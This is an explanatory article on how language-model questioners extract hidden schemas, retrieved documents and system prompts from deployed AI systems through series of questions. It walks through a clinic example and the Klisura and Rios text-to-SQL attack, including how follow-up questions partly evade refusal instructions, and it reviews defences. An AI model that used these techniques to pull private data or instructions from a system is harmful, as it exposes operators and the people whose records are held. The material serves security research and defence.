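# Iterative questioning by language models to extract hidden information from deployed systems

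## The questioning loop and the systems it targets

Iterative questioning is a method of extracting hidden information from a deployed AI system by asking it a series of questions, each based on earlier answers. A language model, called the questioner, uses each answer to infer information that the system's operator meant to keep private, then writes a follow-up question to learn more. The target system might be a company's internal database assistant or a chatbot on a public website. Researchers have used the method, sometimes in the role of attacker and sometimes as testers, to recover database structures, private documents and the instructions that operators give their chatbots.

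The method can succeed even if the operator would allow each question individually. A useful system's answers must correctly reflect the data or instructions it holds, so they carry traces of the hidden material. Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, suspect that this is hard to prevent because a generative model builds its output from its input. They expect that people who use such a system normally will, over time, collect enough answers to estimate what that input contains.

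### Four steps, repeated

Take an invented clinic whose website has a booking assistant. The clinic has given the assistant written instructions and a connection to its appointment records, and it regards both as internal. The questioner goes round four steps:

1. **Ask.** It requests an appointment for knee pain this month. The assistant replies that the month is full but that it can add the caller to the waiting list.
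2. **Interpret the answer.** The clinic keeps a waiting list, and the assistant can write to it.
3. **Update the guess.** A waiting list needs an order, so the instructions or the records probably contain a rule for ranking patients, perhaps by urgency, perhaps by date.
4. **Write the next question.** How does the clinic rank patients on the waiting list?

The assistant replies that urgent referrals come first and that patients who have missed appointments move down. The questioner had not guessed that the clinic records missed appointments and penalises people for them, and can now ask how many it takes to move a patient down. A real patient might well want to know the same things, so nothing in the series would look odd in a log.

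After $t$ rounds, the questioner has a history $H_t$ of $t$ question-and-answer pairs, and it chooses question $t+1$ based on all of them. The same loop is also used outside security. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), a language model tries to reverse-engineer a black box. At each turn, it can gather another observation, test its current hypothesis or stop.

### How hidden material gets in front of the model

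A language model generates output from its input text and what it learned in training. Training rarely covers an operator's private data, so an operator who wants answers based on that data usually puts it into the input. Text-to-SQL systems, retrieval systems and ordinary chatbots do this in different ways.

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases that store data in tables with named columns. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) defines the task as having two inputs, the question $q$ and the schema $S$, which describes the database's tables, columns and data types. The system looks for the most probable query given both, $\hat{Q} = \arg\max_Q \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$. In the paper's example, a question about the number of orders in 2023 becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. The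 model takes from the schema, not the question, the fact that the table has a `year` column separate from the full date. Anyone who sees the query learns that both the table and the column exist, and Klisura and Rios point out that many interfaces show the query so that analysts can check it or learn from it. The schema in the input often also includes descriptions of the columns and the keys that link tables. *AutoLink* (2025) notes that the full schema of a large industrial database can overwhelm the model with irrelevant detail or exceed its input limit, so some systems first select a relevant part. This limits what any one answer can expose, but a series of questions about different parts of the database can still expose the schema piece by piece.

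In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from passages fetched from a document collection. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, attribute its popularity to the limits of training. A model cannot answer from a client's files or yesterday's news if they were not in its training data, and retraining it is expensive or, for a model available only as a service, often impossible. The operator first cuts the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and fetches the passages nearest to it. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, write the model's final input as $p' = p_s \oplus D_k \oplus p$, where the operator's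 instructions $p_s$, the $k$ retrieved documents $D_k$ and the user's question $p$ form one continuous text. The user's question therefore determines which private passages the model reads, and a questioner can steer the search by changing the subject. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that is asked about common side effects of radiation therapy and includes details of an identifiable patient in its reply. In newer designs, according to Tang and colleagues, the model decides whether to search, what to look for and how often, but the passages still end up in its input.

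The $p_s$ in that formula is the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model, which users usually cannot see. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describes it as text that sets out the model's role in the application and often precedes everything else in the input. It may be one line telling the model to be a helpful and concise financial assistant, or many pages of rules. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret, since attackers can work out many of its rules by using the application and observing its behaviour. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) reports that the foundation's 2026 list includes a category named hidden context exposure.

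### The attacker's access

Most experiments give the attacker very little knowledge or access. In the setup used by He and colleagues, the attacker is an end user who can submit any text and read the response, but who does not know the underlying model, system prompt, retrieval method or documents and cannot tamper with the documents or software. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker also knows the general subject of the document collection, which is reasonable because a medical or legal assistant makes its subject public anyway. They test a weaker attacker without this knowledge as well.

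Questions cost money, and services limit how fast a user may send them, so the attacker also has a query budget, the number of questions the questioner may ask. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows 20 attempts per model in its attack on system prompts. *LeakDojo* (2026) likewise assumes a limited number of rounds for RAG systems. The budget makes the choice of the next question matter. The budget needed depends on the leakage per answer, the amount of information one answer gives away, which the theory of leakage measures in bits.

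The person behind the questioner may be an insider. Klisura and Rios consider malicious insiders who may see the generated queries but not the database itself, as well as competitors curious about what an organisation records. With document collections, the motive can be piracy. Wang and colleagues cite construction costs of $120 million for Cyc and $5.1 million for DBpedia, two large knowledge bases, and argue that extraction would let a rival avoid that expense.

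Hired testers also work only by querying the target system. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) presents a testing tool that conversed with an airline agent from a public benchmark and, from text alone, mapped its workflows as 46 activities and 54 transitions between them. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queries medical prediction models to look for flaws that the researchers planted in them. A target system generally cannot distinguish an auditor's well-phrased question from a thief's.

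### Permitted questions and trickery

Much of the published work on extraction relies on getting the model to disobey rather than on asking good questions. Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes levels of authority, with the higher-level instruction taking priority in a conflict. Attackers use trickery to try to upset that order. In NIST's usage, a prompt injection is input that overrides the operator's instructions, and a jailbreak is a prompt intended to get around restrictions on the model's output. Prompt injection came first in OWASP's August 2026 list for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

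A permitted question does not try to override the system's instructions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot with a filter that blocks an attacker's order to repeat all the text it has received. If the attacker instead asks how genetic disorders show themselves and how doctors diagnose and manage them, the chatbot gives a helpful answer that draws on its private document collection. Defences that look for suspicious commands or long passages copied from the documents miss this exchange because it contains neither.

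Many attacks combine the two. In the attack by He and colleagues, each message contains an instruction to repeat documents word for word, a jailbreak that disguises the instruction, and a passage of text that steers the search towards documents not yet seen. Only the steering resembles the clinic example. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares six attacks on RAG systems and adds the same command to all of them except IKEA, Wang and colleagues' method. Zheng and colleagues mix multi-turn conversation with role-play and appeals to authority. A high extraction rate from such a hybrid is weak evidence of what questioning can do by itself. It can also mislead defenders into teaching the model to refuse the command without addressing the questioning.

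Some requests fall between a trick and an ordinary business question, such as asking a database assistant to list its tables. Whether such a request counts as permitted depends largely on whether the operator has written a refusal instruction, a line in the system prompt telling the model not to answer certain questions.

### What a language model adds to scripted probing

An attacker without a questioner can work from a script, which is a fixed list of inputs and a fixed way of searching the outputs. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60 percent of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. But Zheng and colleagues argue that scripted attacks fail against leading models that developers have hardened against direct requests, and that a script cannot find another approach once its first one fails. *SNAPRAG* (2026) similarly divides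 attacks on RAG systems into static ones, which take their questions from fixed datasets, and adaptive ones, which respond to the system's outputs.

A language model is useful here mainly because it can interpret free text. The clinic assistant mentioned its waiting list while explaining that the month was full, and a script that searches for table names or confidentiality markings would have missed it. A language model can also guess what else a system probably contains. When a query takes names from a table called STUDENTS, Klisura and Rios prompt their questioner to propose tables likely to exist beside it, such as COURSES, ENROLLMENTS or GRADES. The questioner can then test a guess with a natural question, such as which courses the students take. If the guess is right, a correct query has to use the tables in question. *AdaptPrint* (2026) uses the same skill to identify which language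 model runs behind a service, by having a model write a natural follow-up question from the previous answer.

Guesses can also waste some of the questioner's limited number of questions, because a target system that holds nothing on a subject tends to reply that it does not know. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a record of failed questions and make the questioner less likely to return to similar subjects.

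### Scoring a reconstruction

To measure success, experimenters compare the questioner's final guess with the truth, which they know when they have set up the target system themselves. Suppose the clinic's database has ten tables. The questioner lists eight, and six of those eight exist. Precision is the share of listed items that are right, here 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of real items that the questioner found, 6/10 = 0.60. The F1 score combines the two in a harmonic mean:

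$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two. A questioner that listed one correct table and stopped would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.1, giving an F1 of about 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.55. Coverage, the share of the hidden material recovered so far, is recall tracked during the questioning.

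The score depends heavily on what counts as an item. Klisura and Rios count a column as correct only if the questioner assigns it to the correct table. A real column assigned to the wrong table counts as two errors, a false pair and a missing true pair. A reconstruction can therefore score well on tables and poorly on columns.

F1 also rewards correct guesses. Any competent language model would guess, before asking anything, that a clinic's database has tables for patients and appointments, and F1 counts such guesses the same as information revealed by the answers. Wang and colleagues checked for this problem in their work on document collections by comparing extraction with and without the collection in place, and by building another collection from recent material that the model had not seen. Without such a check, part of a high score may reflect the questioner's general knowledge rather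 than a leak.

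## Reconstructing a database's structure from the SQL a system writes

Klisura and Rios tried to recover the whole schema behind a text-to-SQL system by asking it questions and reading its replies. They posted the paper in June 2024 and published the final version in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The models they tested are now outdated. The strongest was a January 2024 version of GPT-4. The leak does not depend on those models, because any text-to-SQL system has to use real table and column names for its queries to run.

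A schema contains the names of an organisation's tables and columns, but not the data stored in them, such as patient records or salaries. Competitors may still want those names, and Klisura and Rios warn that they also make SQL injection easier. In that attack, an attacker puts fragments of SQL into an input so that the database runs them, and knowing the table names lets the attacker target specific tables.

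### Why a working query names real tables

Databases match names literally. If a column is named `stu_nm`, a query for `student_name` returns an error. Users can ask about students, pupils or learners, but the model has to translate any of these into the name the database's designer chose. Unless it can guess that name, it has to find it in the schema.

Two studies measured how well language models query a database without its schema. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) tests a way of supplying a language model with the live schema of an Oracle database. This raised the share of correct queries from 2.2 percent, with no schema information, to 62.6 percent. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, copied 30 databases and replaced every table and column name with a code such as `t_8e107`. On the 24 tasks where the documentation showed none of the new names,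 three models made 72 attempts each, and every attempt failed.

A text-to-SQL system reveals real names from the database in the queries it shows, and it can do so even when many of those queries are wrong. Klisura and Rios found that Llama 2 wrote correct SQL for only 37 percent of the test questions, yet the table names recovered from it were almost complete, with an F1 of 0.978. A query with the wrong filter or sum returns a wrong answer, but it may still name real tables.

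Data types leak less directly. A query that reads a column does not normally include the column's type, so a reader has to infer whether the column holds text, numbers or dates from its name or from how the query uses it.

### The attack in four stages

Klisura and Rios explain their method with an invented student database. The attack starts with about 50 inputs that are the same for every target. A few are random keystrokes, included on the assumption that a model with a schema in its input and an instruction to write SQL will write SQL about something in that schema even if the user has asked for nothing. Most of the others ask directly about the database's structure, such as which tables contain dates or how the tables are related. In the example, one reply is `SELECT name FROM STUDENTS;`.

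In the second stage, the questioner reads all the replies and writes out the probable schema as `CREATE TABLE` statements, the SQL commands that define tables and their columns. It gets a table and a column from the reply above and infers that the column holds text. It also guesses that there are related tables, here COURSES, ENROLLMENTS and GRADES.

The third stage is where the follow-up questions come in. The questioner receives its own first guess and writes 30 questions in ordinary language that might expose whatever is missing. One of them asks for the names of the courses that students are enrolled in. The final paper describes only what the questioner could deduce from the answer, but Klisura and Rios printed a possible reply in their first version. It selects `course_name` from a table called COURSES, and it reaches that table by this route:

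`COURSES JOIN ENROLLMENTS ON COURSES.course_id = ENROLLMENTS.course_id`

A second join connects ENROLLMENTS to STUDENTS through `student_id`. An ordinary question about courses has confirmed two guessed tables, placed five columns in their tables and shown which columns link the three tables. The reply contains nothing about GRADES.

In the last stage, the questioner extracts the final schema from the replies to both the opening inputs and the follow-ups. It works from the SQL this time, so it should leave out any guessed table that never appeared in a reply.

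The cycle can repeat, but Klisura and Rios ran it once, so the questioner adapted to the target only once. It wrote all 30 follow-up questions before receiving any answers to them. This loop is much cruder than the one in the clinic example, where every question built on the last reply. Klisura and Rios put the cost of one attack on one model at a few cents.

### Databases, targets and rival attacks

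Two public benchmarks supplied most of the test databases. Spider has 200 databases from 138 subject areas, with an average of 5.1 tables each. BIRD, which was designed to be closer to real use, has 95, with an average of 7.38 tables each. Klisura and Rios worried that the models had been trained on both benchmarks, so they also made 100 new databases with an average of 6.2 tables each.

Three of the six targets, T5-Large, SQLCoder and Code Llama, had received extra training on pairs of questions and SQL queries. The other three, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, were general-purpose models that got their task from an instruction. Every target received the full schema with each question. The paper also calls the questioner GPT-4, but an appendix identifies it as GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

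Comparing the full attack with two baselines should show where the information came from. The first baseline was a single direct request for the schema. The second used the opening inputs and the first guess, but left out the follow-up questions and the invitation to guess further tables. The F1 scores below are for the direct request, the opening inputs and the full attack, in that order. A "pair" is a column together with its table.

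| Target | Spider, table names | Spider, pairs | BIRD, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 0.286 / 0.625 / 0.746 | 0.026 / 0.311 / 0.369 | 0.030 / 0.138 / 0.144 |
| SQLCoder | 0.401 / 0.703 / 0.777 | 0.086 / 0.684 / 0.714 | 0.072 / 0.348 / 0.337 |
| Code Llama | 0.419 / 0.975 / 0.994 | 0.226 / 0.949 / 0.961 | 0.183 / 0.478 / 0.497 |
| Llama 2 | 0.532 / 0.910 / 0.978 | 0.378 / 0.843 / 0.877 | 0.169 / 0.411 / 0.409 |
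| Llama 3 | 0.401 / 0.847 / 0.852 | 0.081 / 0.689 / 0.741 | 0.056 / 0.296 / 0.294 |
| GPT-4 | 0.474 / 0.984 / 0.973 | 0.337 / 0.792 / 0.857 | 0.187 / 0.393 / 0.352 |

### What the follow-up questions added

The opening inputs revealed most of the schema before the questioner wrote any questions. With GPT-4 on Spider, the score for table names was 0.474 with the direct request, 0.984 with the opening inputs and 0.973 after the follow-ups. The follow-ups did help with columns, where the score for pairs rose from 0.337 with the direct request to 0.792 with the opening inputs and 0.857 after the follow-ups. Averaged over the six targets, the opening inputs scored 0.52 higher than the direct request on Spider's pairs, and the follow-ups added another 0.04.

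On BIRD, the follow-ups did not help on average. The score for pairs fell for four of the six targets, with the largest drop for GPT-4, from 0.393 to 0.352. Scores for pairs on BIRD are low for every target, even where the score for table names is high (0.942 for GPT-4). Klisura and Rios do not say why. One plausible reason is that a question about a wide table needs only a few of its columns, so a correct query leaves out the rest.

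Klisura and Rios attribute GPT-4's strong result without follow-ups to its tendency to return the entire schema when asked, despite instructions to write only SQL. A single direct request does not always trigger this, but dozens of differently worded requests make it more likely that at least one will. If that is what happened, much of the GPT-4 result has little to do with inferring the schema from correct answers.

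The follow-up questions did help, as the paper's example of a small music database shows. The real schema has three tables and 17 columns. The first guess included all three tables and a genre table that did not exist, and 13 of its 15 columns were real. After the follow-ups, the genre table was gone and all 15 listed columns were real, which raised the F1 score for table-column pairs from 0.81 to 0.94. The revised guess had gained three real columns but lost one, the date of the festival's ceremony. The guessed types were less accurate. The questioner reasonably inferred from their names that `release_date` and `issue_date` were dates, but the database stores both as text. The final score is only 0.75 when types are also counted.

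The same pattern appears on a larger scale in the 100 new databases, for which Klisura and Rios report precision and recall separately. For all six targets, the follow-ups raised the precision of the pairs and lowered their recall. With GPT-4 as the target, precision rose from 0.688 to 0.859 while recall fell from 0.846 to 0.797. With Llama 3, precision rose from 0.643 to 0.892 and recall fell from 0.882 to 0.745. The follow-ups mainly helped the questioner drop its mistakes. There was little left to discover at the table level, because the opening inputs had already exposed every table for four of the six targets.

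The loss of recall is odd because the final stage works from all the opening replies plus the new ones. The evidence for the lost columns was still there, but the questioner evidently left them out of the final schema. Because a more careful reading of the same replies would have kept these columns, the scores understate how much the target revealed.

The full attack asks about 80 questions and the rival without follow-ups asks about 50, so the 0.04 improvement could come from adapting the questions or just from asking more of them. No run used 80 fixed inputs without follow-ups, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

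### Random strings and the refusal instruction

Klisura and Rios also ran the attack with only random strings as opening inputs. The "zero-knowledge" in their title means that the attacker needs to know nothing about the database, and is unrelated to the cryptographic technique of that name. The questioner still recovered table names on Spider with an F1 of 0.959 from Code Llama, 0.893 from Llama 2 and 0.652 from GPT-4. For T5-Large and SQLCoder, random strings did as well as the full set of opening inputs, because both models had learned to produce SQL and would do so in reply to anything.

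Klisura and Rios tested the obvious fix, which is to tell the model to refuse. They instructed the three general-purpose models, with examples, to answer "N/A" if the input was gibberish, had no bearing on the database, or asked about the schema itself. For GPT-4, this worked very well against the crudest attacks. On Spider's table names, the score for random strings alone fell from 0.652 to 0.014, and for the direct request from 0.474 to 0.035. The full attack still scored 0.772 on table names and 0.515 on pairs, down from 0.973 and 0.857.

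The 30 follow-ups got past the instruction only partly because they looked like ordinary business questions. The opening inputs alone scored 0.726 against the protected GPT-4, although most of them ask for exactly what the instruction forbids. A few have a legitimate answer, such as a request for the smallest and largest values in the numeric columns, which requires a real query with real column names. But the size of the score suggests that GPT-4 also followed the instruction inconsistently, and over dozens of attempts, occasional lapses are enough to reveal the database's structure.

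The follow-ups then raised the score for table names from 0.726 to 0.772 and the score for pairs from 0.435 to 0.515. With the refusal instruction in place, they improved all of GPT-4's scores on both benchmarks, including the score for pairs on BIRD, which they had lowered without the instruction. This is the experiment's best evidence that the questioning itself helps, though the effect is modest. When direct requests stop working reliably, questions that the system is supposed to answer help more, because a system that refused them would be useless.

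The average gain from follow-ups may also be within the noise. Klisura and Rios report results for the protected Llama models twice for the same setting, and the two sets differ without explanation. Llama 2's score for pairs on Spider is 0.822 in one place and 0.770 in the other, and Llama 3's is 0.694 and 0.619. Those gaps are larger than that gain. Klisura and Rios also give no margins of error. Khoeurn and colleagues ran every condition three times in their own text-to-SQL tests and found that about a fifth of tasks changed outcome between one run and the next.

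Whichever figure is right, the instruction did little to protect the Llama models. The full attack recovered table names from protected Llama 2 with an F1 of at least 0.904, and random strings alone still reached 0.502. On the new databases, the instruction mostly failed to protect even GPT-4, and the full attack scored 0.983 on table names. Klisura and Rios don't explain this either. They recommend showing the model only the parts of the schema the user may see. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a later paper that both co-wrote, tests how well models enforce such permissions themselves.

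### More opening inputs

A determined attacker could send more than 50 opening inputs, so Klisura and Rios repeated the full attack with 100 and 300. The scores below are for 50, 100 and 300 inputs, in that order.

| Target | Spider, table names | BIRD, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 0.746 / 0.527 / 0.363 | 0.144 / 0.134 / 0.075 |
| SQLCoder | 0.777 / 0.515 / 0.436 | 0.337 / 0.260 / 0.157 |
| Code Llama | 0.994 / 0.979 / 0.986 | 0.497 / 0.466 / 0.481 |
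| Llama 2 | 0.978 / 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.409 / 0.417 / 0.518 |
| Llama 3 | 0.852 / 0.940 / 0.968 | 0.294 / 0.317 / 0.352 |
| GPT-4 | 0.973 / 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.352 / 0.458 / 0.601 |
| GPT-4 with refusal instruction | 0.772 / 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.234 / 0.275 / 0.347 |

More inputs helped against the three general-purpose models but sharply lowered the scores for T5-Large and SQLCoder. Between 50 and 300 inputs, the score for table names fell by more than half for T5-Large and from 0.777 to 0.436 for SQLCoder. Klisura and Rios write that more inputs generally help "across all models and datasets" and do not discuss these declines.

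The most likely explanation is that the extra inputs produced many false names. Both models answer noise with SQL, and some of that SQL refers to tables that do not exist. On the new databases, the first guess made from SQLCoder's replies contained 99.8 percent of the real tables, but only 57 percent of the tables it listed were real. If extra inputs add more invented names but hardly any new real ones, precision falls, and F1 falls with it. There are no separate precision and recall figures for the runs with 100 and 300 inputs, so this remains a guess. If it is right, an attacker who collects more replies from an unreliable model needs some way to tell real names from false ones. Follow-up questions are one way to do this, but the questioner had only 30 of them regardless of the number of opening inputs.

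GPT-4's results are suspicious for the opposite reason. With 300 inputs, its score for pairs on Spider was a perfect 1.000, so the questioner listed every column of every database and no wrong ones. With types included, the score was 0.994, up from 0.698 with 100 inputs. Ordinary queries seldom touch every column and do not state types, so GPT-4 seems to have printed its schema somewhere in the 300 replies. If so, the result shows how hard it is to keep a model to its output format over hundreds of attempts. It is not evidence that a reader can work out a schema from correct SQL.

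The bottom row is the most troubling for anyone relying on a refusal instruction. With 50 inputs, the instruction seemed to protect about a fifth of GPT-4's table names. With 100, it protected almost none, although it protected the columns better.

### Small databases

Klisura and Rios acknowledge that their test databases are small, with five to seven tables on average, while real ones can have hundreds or thousands. Eighty questions is a lot for five tables. When they split BIRD by size, the scores for table names dropped in databases with ten or more tables, especially for T5-Large and SQLCoder, though the scores for Code Llama and Llama 2 held up. The protected GPT-4 also revealed noticeably less of the larger databases. Klisura and Rios suspect that more opening inputs would offset this, but their runs with 100 and 300 inputs make that doubtful for the two weakest targets.

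Size also matters because a system with a large schema may select only the relevant part for each question. All six targets received the complete schema with every question, so any reply, even one to gibberish, could expose any table. Random strings would presumably be much less effective against a system that selects first, and an attacker would have to ask about the right subjects. Follow-up questions might well matter more in such a system than they did in this experiment, but nobody tested that.

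### Guessing and remembering names

The experiment has no control that measures how much of the score came from guessing, but one result unintentionally comes close. When the protected GPT-4 refused nearly all the random strings, the questioner had almost no information to work from and its F1 for table names was 0.014, so guessing without information scores close to zero.

Some errors that Klisura and Rios describe hint that the questioner guesses names after its first real clue. In some cases the reconstruction had SSN where the real table name was SocialSecurity, or STUDENT where it was STUDENTS. A questioner that copied names out of correct SQL would rarely make such mistakes, so either the target got the name wrong or the questioner supplied its own. The scoring treats both mismatches as complete failures, although a human attacker would have learned nearly everything from them. Strict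 matching therefore misses some of the leak, although lucky guesses inflate the score elsewhere.

How much of a database's structure a model can guess depends on how the tables and columns are named. Khoeurn and colleagues had an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro infer these names from a glossary of business terms, and it solved 76.8 percent of 135 tasks. When they replaced the names with codes, it solved 22.2 percent, and they attribute the remaining successes to sample queries in the glossary that contained the codes. Their glossary closely mirrored the real names, which made the task easier than guessing from a few replies. The names in benchmark databases are guessable, but those in a company's database may not be after thirty years of accumulated abbreviations.

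Models may also remember the benchmarks. In *LuthorSQL*, Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 questions from benchmarks including BIRD's training set and a variant of Spider, without showing it any schema. It reproduced between 48 and 92 percent of the official SQL answers word for word, depending on the benchmark. A questioner that had memorised Spider this well could recognise one of its databases from a single table name and recall the rest of its schema.

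This concern predated Klisura and Rios's work. *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) compared GPT models' text-to-SQL performance on Spider and on Termite, a collection created so that it could not have been in any model's training data. According to the summary in *SPENCE* (2026), accuracy was considerably lower on Termite, which suggests that the high scores on Spider are partly due to memorization.

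Klisura and Rios made their 100 new databases to answer this objection, and the attack did just as well on them. With GPT-4 as the target, it scored 0.998 on table names and 0.823 on pairs. But they had created the new schemas by prompting GPT-4 for tables and columns in each of 20 subject areas, under human supervision. This rules out memory of a published benchmark but not guessing, which it may even make easier, because a GPT model was reading another GPT model's queries about databases that GPT-4 had designed. All three models are likely to associate similar columns with a table of customers.

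Renaming the tables and columns would make the test cleaner. If every name were a meaningless code, as in the databases of Khoeurn and colleagues, the questioner could not guess or remember any of them, so each correct name would have to come from a reply. The questioner would also find it harder to write sensible follow-ups, because the codes would not indicate what the database is about. A fair version might keep a few descriptive names and replace the rest.

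### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the attack on models from 2025 or 2026. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) use Klisura and Rios's attack as their example of schema leakage in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI systems that work with data. They observe that a system can expose its database's structure through generated queries and error messages even when it returns no data. They distinguish this leak from the others they catalogue because it comes chiefly from the system's normal output rather than from an adversary's actions.

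Progress since 2024 has probably made reconstruction harder in one way and easier in others. A newer target may follow a refusal instruction more consistently, which would weaken the opening inputs, but it also writes better SQL. With a tool that let it inspect the database, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 97.4 percent of 227 questions that Memon and colleagues wrote about databases published after its training data ended. Each correct query had to use real table and column names. If an interface showed such queries to users, a questioner would have fewer false names to sort out than it had with T5-Large or SQLCoder. The questioner would also be a stronger model and could adapt after every reply instead of only once.

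The closest thing to recent evidence is an Amazon study, *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (Zhang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which tested two agents that answer questions about a retailer's supply chain by writing SQL. A testing tool generated 90 adversarial inputs, and the team recorded ten cases in which an agent leaked information about its schema, which they rated as highly severe. The agent with the more complex schema produced four times as many security findings as the other. The inputs were attacks, including prompt injection, rather than questions an analyst would ask. On a separate set of 40 ordinary analytical questions, the agents wrote some faulty SQL and in one case invented parts of a schema, but the evaluators checked those answers for correctness, not for what they disclosed. No one tried to reconstruct a schema from the ten leaks.

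## Keeping a database's structure out of the answers

The refusal instruction that Klisura and Rios tested left the whole schema in the model's input and relied on the model to withhold it. Other defences remove parts of the schema before the model receives it, control what the model writes, or check the query afterwards. Several of them protect the data in a column but still reveal the column's name.

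Suppose a hospital has a table called `staff` with the columns `name`, `ward`, `hourly_wage`, `hours_worked` and `salary`. Nurses help plan shifts and estimate their cost, so they are allowed to read every column except `salary`. A nurse asks what each Ward 4 staff member earns in a year, and the natural query is `SELECT name, salary FROM staff WHERE ward = 4`.

The database itself can stop this query. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives each job role permission to read or change particular tables and columns, and the database rejects any query that exceeds those permissions. This protects the salary figures, but the model has already written the query. If the interface shows it, the nurse learns that `staff` has a `salary` column.

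### Putting the rules in the prompt

The simplest defence is to list the nurse's permissions beside the schema and tell the model to refuse any question that needs more. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (July 2026) measured how well models follow such rules. They took 53 databases from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, a newer benchmark modelled on company workloads. A language model generated job roles for each database, with permissions down to the column, and four specialists reviewed them. Software added two or three roles with broader access, bringing the total to five to nine per database. For each pair of role and question, a program listed the columns used in the benchmark's official SQL answer. If the role lacked permission for any of them, the correct response was a refusal.

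The table shows each model's violation rate, which is the share of all questions where it either wrote SQL when it should have refused or used something outside the role's permissions. The last column shows the share of permitted BIRD questions that the model answered correctly within the rules. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Violations, Spider | Violations, BIRD | Violations, LiveSQLBench | Correct, BIRD |
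|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 17.8 | 59.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 2.1 | 8.8 | 26.8 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, coding | 33.6 | 49.9 | 45.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 21.2 | 35.3 | 66.6 |
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 48.7 | 65.1 | 82.0 | 61.2 |

Snowflake's model, a SQL specialist, hardly ever refused. About 65 percent of the BIRD questions called for a refusal, and the model broke the rules on 65 percent of all the questions. Evidently, a model can be good at SQL without following permissions. All 13 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better.

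Only some violations reveal a forbidden name. GPT-5-mini broke the rules on 12.7 percent of BIRD questions, but in about two thirds of those cases it used only permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. It named a forbidden column in about 4.5 percent of its replies. At that rate, 80 questions, the number in Klisura and Rios's attack, would produce three or four such replies. Fei and Yang also found that violations became more common as questions required more joins, which show a questioner how the tables connect.

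### Removing columns from the prompt

Before the system builds the prompt, role-based schema filtering removes the parts of the schema that the user's role may not use. For the nurse's question, the model would receive `staff` with four columns and could not copy the fifth. Klisura and Rios recommend this on the principle of least privilege, under which users get only the access they need. They also cite research suggesting that models write more accurate SQL when they see the entire schema. That should matter little here, because the remaining columns are enough to answer any question the nurse is allowed to ask.

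Fei and Yang ran five models on BIRD with the full schema and again with the filtered one. The counts below are averages per run of 1,534 questions, with the full-schema count first.

| Model | Queries naming a real forbidden column | Queries naming a non-existent column | Violation rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake-R1-7B | 589 / 236 | 6 / 15 | 65.1 / 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 516 / 247 | 8 / 36 | 56.2 / 43.2 |
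| DeepSeek V3.2, coding | 495 / 245 | 1 / 10 | 49.9 / 40.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 / 23 | 2 / 3 | 33.4 / 29.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 / 144 | 0 / 0 | 12.7 / 26.8 |

Filtering at least halved the number of forbidden names for three of the models but doubled it for GPT-5-mini. This is probably because a careful model with the full schema can recognize that a question needs a forbidden column and refuse. If filtering has removed the column, the model can't tell that the question is off limits, so it tries to answer.

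With the filtered schema, GPT-5-mini named a real hidden column 144 times per run and never named one that did not exist. Fei and Yang treat these names as guesses, though they are suspiciously accurate for guesses. Some are easy to guess because a column that links two tables often has the same name in both. The model probably remembered others, since BIRD is public and Memon and colleagues found that a newer model could recite many benchmark answers. If so, filtering should work better on a private database than it did here.

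The comparison does not measure how many answers are correct, so it is unknown how much filtering reduces accuracy. Wrongful refusals stayed below 2 percent for all five models in both settings, which suggests that the reduction is small.

### Replacing names with symbols

*MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) also changes the schema before the main model sees it, but protects it from a different party, the outside company that runs the model. It is for organisations that want to use a powerful model without sending that company sensitive names.

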